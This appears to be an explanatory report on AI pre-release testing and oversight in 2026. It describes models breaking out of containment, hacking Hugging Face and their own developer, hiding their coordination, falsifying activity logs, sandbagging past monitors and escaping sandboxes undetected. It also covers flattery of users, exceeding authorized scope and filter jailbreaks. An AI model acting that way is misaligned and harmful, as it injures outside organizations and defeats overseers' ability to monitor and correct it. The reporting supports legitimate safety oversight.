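The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models before release since soon after Britain founded it in 2023, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. In September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story on September 24, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the request was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies."

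The official said this policy applied to every new frontier model. But Britain's AISI had helped attack Fable 5's filters in the weeks before the June launch. Either the British testers had waited their turn for access, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and it announced that only a set of US organizations could use the model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to bring in partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

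On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so that American developers could give AISI models before release without getting into trouble with the US government. Reuters, in a story carried by the Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), wrote that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. The system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a section on AISI's tests, which is consistent with the Telegraph's report.

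The September request was only about who should go first, but if the US government takes the full 30 days and the developer then releases the model at once, AISI has no time to test it before release. The US government loses something too, because British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and a flaw that AISI finds may well exist in both countries.

### The task force since October

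In October the White House moved toward requiring companies to report security incidents involving their models. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on October 9 that developers must do so. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes who does what. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk that covers biosecurity and the control of models as well as cybersecurity, a wider scope than the June order's.

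The task force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. It is working from an accord that Trump signed with the chief executives of AI companies in September and called "morally binding".

On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and accepted deadlines for setting up internal controls on model safety. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories and describes the accord as nonbinding. Auditors and internal controls could help with oversight while only a developer's staff have a model, but they don't determine who gets it next or how the government chooses trusted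 partners.

### Secrecy, consent and the excluded

The government has a good reason to keep its cyber test secret. If it published the test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the Americans fear most. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the system. The government could tell applicants how to qualify as a trusted partner, how long a decision takes and who hears an appeal without revealing anything about the test. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the order doesn't require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

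Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Others question whether the rules are voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the White House was running a system of soft compliance. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, she thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

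The events of June give this view considerable support. A developer that turned down a request for early access would know that the Commerce Department had shut down a rival's two best models with a letter. But no large developer is known to have refused, so outsiders can only guess what would happen if one did. GPT-5.6 also went on general sale after 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for, so the government didn't use its influence to hold the model back for long.

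Defenders of informal methods can also point to speed. The order allowed 60 days for a framework, while a law can take Congress years, and several generations of models may be released in that time. But informal decisions are fast only when officials agree, and the order itself was weeks late because they didn't. As of early August, according to 高, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick shared the lead. A published rule takes longer to write, but companies can then plan around it. Five Democratic senators made roughly this point when they wrote to the White House before the August meeting. They asked what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's, and said that companies needed clear rules instead of changing instructions.

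The arrangement gives the NSA director unusual power over a technology the NSA wants to use. The agency collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so it has a reason to want a capable model and to be slow to share it. There is no evidence that this motive has influenced any decision, and few other agencies would have the expertise to judge advanced cyber abilities. But a classified threshold makes such influence hard to detect. Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious candidate and already tests unreleased models, but the order gives its parent body only a consulting role.

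The other complaint about the framework concerns competition. The coalition that wanted it published argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because they have read the rules while smaller and open-source companies mostly haven't. Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The advantage in the review itself is probably small, because few companies can build a model that would be covered, and the government had to consult them. It is likely larger among the customers. A security company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can use it to improve its products. Companies that don't know the criteria for getting a model early can't work toward meeting them. A company that Anthropic left out when it chose the partners could still try OpenAI or Google, but if the government has to approve every list, a company that it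 rejects has nowhere else to apply.

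## Does testing before release find problems that change decisions?

Almost every proposal for early access relies on somebody testing a model before its public release. Such tests justify the delay if they find faults the developer missed and the developer then fixes them or holds the model back. Outside testers have repeatedly found flaws in safeguards, and developers have fixed them. Cases in which an outsider's test stopped a release are much harder to find.

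### What a useful test needs

Testers need time, because a single attempt at a hard task can take a current model more than half a day, and people may need weeks to find a way past a new filter. They need the version that will go on sale, since a developer may keep training a model until shortly before launch. They also need to test it with its safeguards off, to measure its full abilities, and with them on, to learn how hard they are to get around.

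The model's written reasoning helps testers tell a mistake from a deliberate shortcut, and it may show whether the model identified the task as a test. Testers also need the freedom to publish, because otherwise they can only try to persuade the developer, and nobody else can check whether the developer acted on their findings.

Testing only the final version of a model comes too late for some problems, including many of the risks of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the faults behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. Some outside testers get earlier versions. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that testers of its o3 model had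 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

The table compares some of the main arrangements of 2026.

| Arrangement | Time | What the testers get | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GPT-5.6 | 13 days between limited and general release, plus an earlier preview | The model, and answers from OpenAI's technical staff | Officials reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June |
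| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Four days for the network test | A pre-release version with its cyber safeguards off | AISI published the results after launch |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing since October | Access like an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say |
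| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with unedited reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

None of these testers is known to have a formal power to stop a release.

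### What governments can find and say

CAISI probably had more influence over a release date than any other outside tester in 2026. It evaluated GPT-5.6 while only about 20 organizations had access. Quartz reported that the model's coding, biology and cybersecurity abilities were among the reasons for the scrutiny, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the agency's questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration then approved a broad release.

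The public doesn't know what those concerns were. OpenAI may have fixed a serious flaw or only explained its existing safeguards better. The delay began before CAISI had finished its evaluation, so a bad test result may not have caused it. The case shows that a government tester can make a company wait, but outsiders can't tell whether the wait made GPT-5.6 safer.

CAISI used to publish more. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government.

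Private testers also examined GPT-5.6, and they had more freedom to publish. METR released its evaluation of Sol on June 26, the day the limited preview began. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, in which Apollo compared the model with earlier checkpoints. Unlike CAISI, neither organization could make OpenAI wait.

Britain's AISI also publishes reports, and it depends on developers' consent for access to their models. The US government interrupted that access for a time in September. AISI's reports sometimes don't name a model's developer. In December, it included results for a model code-named DERWENT without saying who made it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Leaving out the name protects AISI's access to unreleased models, but readers can't tell which company has a problem to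 fix.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six evaluators, and Anthropic can't block their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

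Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose all this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

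Redactions mattered less in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR counted five redactions and judged that disclosing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. By November, METR had far more access to the company, but its readers had to take more of what it reported on trust.

METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating AI research. METR published an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report to reflect the updated review. This improved the written case for the model, but customers already had it, so the review could not affect the decision to release it.

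Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. Anthropic's own standard of independence is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Financial auditors have to meet stricter rules. Gyges wrote in September, before the arrangement began, and METR's openness about the November redactions is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic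 can revoke METR's access.

OpenAI's program is more limited. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who don't run the company will read them.

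Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about these models, and other testers will never get access to them through a release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes these terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organizations but thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning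 run so far (a stage in which the model learns by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx wants evaluators to talk to employees because "they help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that the field has no standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

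OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers usually give software makers the same time. But if the delay lasts past the launch, customers will start using the model before they learn about the problem. OpenAI's pilots have only just begun, so it is too early to know whether they will change a decision.

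### Safeguards against misuse

Outside testing has the best record with safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and the government testers' findings led it to repair two flaws it had missed. The first let testers get past a filter entirely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. The second let them build a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the filters. Anthropic decided that patching that one technique wasn't enough, so it restructured its safeguards.

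The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring also found several new weaknesses without having to wait for a launch.

Safeguards suit this kind of testing because a tester can easily see whether the filter blocked the forbidden answer, and the developer can reproduce the attack. A filter is also separate software, so the developer can change it without retraining the model. The developer can keep trying a known jailbreak on later models, as OpenAI did with Astra.

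Developers learn less from a failed attack than from a successful one. The long testing before Fable 5's launch may have made the model much safer, but it couldn't rule out a remaining way through the filters, and Amazon's researchers turned out to have one.

### Dangerous abilities

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is a simulated company network named Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks had a weak path built in for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find mistakes that the network's builders didn't know they had made.

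GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its test networks before.

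The test conditions favored the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the testers disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within those 15 hours.

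AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. The public got the results on December 1, when GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months.

The test doesn't seem to have changed OpenAI's plans, because the company had already given both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI's results agreed with it. That agreement is useful to anyone who suspected OpenAI of exaggerating. Britain's cyber security agency also told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately, a decision that didn't depend on the release date.

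OpenAI's own testing had more effect. After its August warning about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran further evaluations and rated the model Critical, which required stronger safeguards under its safety policy. Testing the model's abilities therefore changed the conditions under which OpenAI sold it, as developers' safety policies are supposed to ensure.

A test of a model's abilities is most conclusive when the model succeeds. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, or because it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in an evaluation without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, though OpenAI's broader tests found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. Still, there is more reason to doubt a low score now than there was a year ago.

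### Alignment

Alignment testing checks whether a model does what its developer and users intend when it could do something else. In one well-known case, such testing failed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

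OpenAI published an account of its mistake on May 2, 2025. The update had done well on automatic tests. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it, which counted in its favor, though they may have liked it partly because it flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could back them up, and it trusted the favorable results. The limited trial did produce a warning, but the people who gave it couldn't stop the release.

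OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even where it couldn't measure them perfectly. In September 2026, it blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what a user had authorized, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

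This is the clearest case of a pre-release test stopping a release, and the developer seems to have acted alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI set the standard and could lower it for a later model. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. A company with no acceptable model on sale, or with a rival far ahead, would find it harder to wait.

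Withholding a model from release keeps it from customers, but OpenAI's staff might still use it. By September, however, the company had added an alignment evaluation that can also block internal use.

Outsiders have found alignment problems too, but their findings have tended to reach the public after launch. On September 29, nearly four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model had invented identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be true even though Astra ran these attacks in more than a quarter of the simulations.

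AISI began to take this behavior seriously after Mythos 5 did something similar to real people in July, a month after Anthropic launched it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was working on a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected outside people or organizations. Anthropic responded with better containment and monitoring and new practices for third-party evaluators (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Such tests can reveal bad behavior, and the OpenAI case shows that a developer may act on it, but the tests give much weaker grounds for calling a model safe.

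### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's alignment evaluations, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This suspicion may not have changed how the model behaved, but the testers had few cases without it to compare with.

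After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in repeats of the exercise. They disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it came from training, Anthropic has fixed much of the problem, but if it came from awareness, the newer models may be no safer outside a test.

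Test results can still be useful when a model suspects that the situation isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigation of the incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. Good behavior from a suspicious model deserves less weight, since the suspicion could be the cause.

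Testers have relied on a model's written reasoning to find out what it suspects or intends, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that some of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

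In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in each one, about one in six of its runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and the models were following instructions, so the experiment measured whether they could escape undetected, not how often they would try.

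Testing misses other faults because they are rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of missing it, while a product with a million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Before Astra's release, OpenAI ran a much larger test, a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and found about half as many serious warnings as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that size would almost certainly catch a one-in-10,000 fault if the fault can occur in such tasks, but it would still miss a one-in-a-million fault about 95% of the time. Tasks from OpenAI's engineers would also reveal little about how a model treats a lonely or angry person, which is where the GPT-4o update went wrong.

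## What went wrong with models before their release

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. This is the clearest known case of an unreleased model harming outsiders, and OpenAI has since published enough detail to show when its staff saw warnings. Anthropic has also reported smaller break-ins during tests and reckless behavior by early versions of Mythos Preview that its staff were using.

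### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must write a working attack for a known software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, two models took part in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol had a small role, and a research model of similar size carried out most of it. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

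OpenAI meant each agent (one running copy of a model) to work alone in a sealed environment. It had also switched off the filters that customers get. The table shows what happened and who knew about it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents start leaving each other messages on a shared internal service and get onto the internet | One OpenAI team sees some of this in late May |
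| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm during a cyber test | On-call staff trace it to the agents and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders don't grasp the importance of the messages |
| July 7–8 | Cyber tests resume, and agents are soon back on the internet | OpenAI's staff don't notice |
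| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder and shuts it out, but can't identify it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but nobody knows the source |
| July 19–20 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports | Everyone |

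The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. They also collected passwords and keys to other systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services and used two of them to support the attack.

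Agents were also attacking OpenAI. By July 19 they had administrator access to part of its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted that they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the episode did not affect customer data.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. An alarm went off on June 27, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The people on call worked out that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found a more serious problem and repaired the service the agents had taken over. But the leaders didn't know how much the agents had been cooperating, and the tests resumed two days later.

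Letting the behavior continue may have made the model worse. Some of its training happened while agents had the message board and internet access, and when OpenAI closed those routes, agents found new ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious cases of unauthorized communication became more frequent over one of the model's training runs. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating by getting around their limits.

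An outsider who learned of one of these warnings could have ended the harm sooner by persuading someone to stop the tests. OpenAI had no embedded evaluators until November, but the June 27 alarm and the July 5 discovery both came during CAISI's 13-day government review of GPT-5.6. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told CAISI about either event.

Automatic monitoring would probably have worked faster than an outside reviewer. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In July, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but not these tests. An outside reviewer could have pointed out months earlier that the tests weren't monitored, which would have been easier than interpreting an alarm on the night it went off.

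Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting the agents off on July 13, without help from OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI learned that its models were responsible. A quicker discovery would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have protected OpenAI's own systems, where agents remained active until July 19.

### What kind of harm this was

The break-in is evidence that a model can do serious harm before the public has it. It also shows why rules that apply at release can't prevent all such harm. Under the US framework, for instance, the timing of early government access depends on a planned release date, and the research model didn't have one.

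The case is weaker evidence about ordinary internal use, because the agents were running without the usual safeguards on a hacking test that asked them to attack software. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI has reported one milder failure outside such tests. The model for long tasks that it paused in July had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

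Some of the agents were running a model the public already had, GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters on the public version. Sol had gone on general sale on July 9, two days before the break-in. Releasing it earlier or later would not have protected Hugging Face.

The case is mainly relevant to the worry that models may misbehave unnoticed. It provides little evidence about theft, or about leaders who misuse an obedient model. METR had concluded from its work in the spring that agents could not hide a large rogue operation from an active investigation. The July agents crashed a service and set off alarms, but for much of the time nobody was investigating them.

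### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior during three visits to the company totaling six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

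OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of making contact with each other. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

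Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while a few refused. OpenAI quotes one that wrote in its reasoning, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

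METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. These were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. Investigators depend on such records after an incident.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore didn't examine why staff let the test continue on June 27, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and it cut some details of how the research model was trained and used.

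The team also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It acknowledged that, when editing the report, it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. To its credit, OpenAI twice asked the team back and gave it more data after the researchers pointed out gaps.

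### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI said it published its July 21 statement to help defenders understand what had happened, and didn't cite a legal duty to do so. But it had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and had evidence that included the name of an OpenAI server.

The fuller account came five weeks later. Three days after the first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The week the August reports came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed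 OpenAI. Other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents and contains much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. OpenAI also hasn't explained why the team that saw the message board in May didn't get the news to the people who handled the July 5 incident, but says it is still reviewing that.

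The number of models involved was also unclear for a time. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites an unnamed source who told Bloomberg that a third, partly trained model had taken part. OpenAI names only two models in the break-in, but its August report adds that a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. METR couldn't rule out that other models had a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face.

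A law might not have produced a report any sooner. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, and the bill names this incident as an example. But it would require companies to report certain events only if they happen outside structured testing.

### The August restrictions on Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks. It then restricted its own use of Astra, a model that had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including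 in training and tests.

OpenAI limited what its own staff could do with Astra after concluding that the model's cyber abilities might be critical. Companies more often restrict a model when they sell it. OpenAI announced the decision the day after reaching that conclusion. The launch slipped by several weeks, a company spokesperson said in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

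OpenAI made this decision under its own safety policy and chose to announce it. The statement didn't specify which activities had stopped or for how long, so outsiders couldn't check how much the pause changed. Astra is not known to have caused any harm that earlier scrutiny could have cut short. But the model that broke back into OpenAI's systems on July 19 came from the same family as Astra, so the company had reason for caution almost three weeks before the announcement.

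Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found six where Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. An outside partner, Irregular, ran the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet even though the models were told it wasn't.

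Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and kept going. It got credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model persuaded itself that the whole thing was a simulation. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this progression, because the models faced different tasks.

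Of the three models, only the research model was certainly unreleased when it did this. Anthropic says the earliest incidents date from April but doesn't give a date for each, so it's unclear whether the other two had been released yet.

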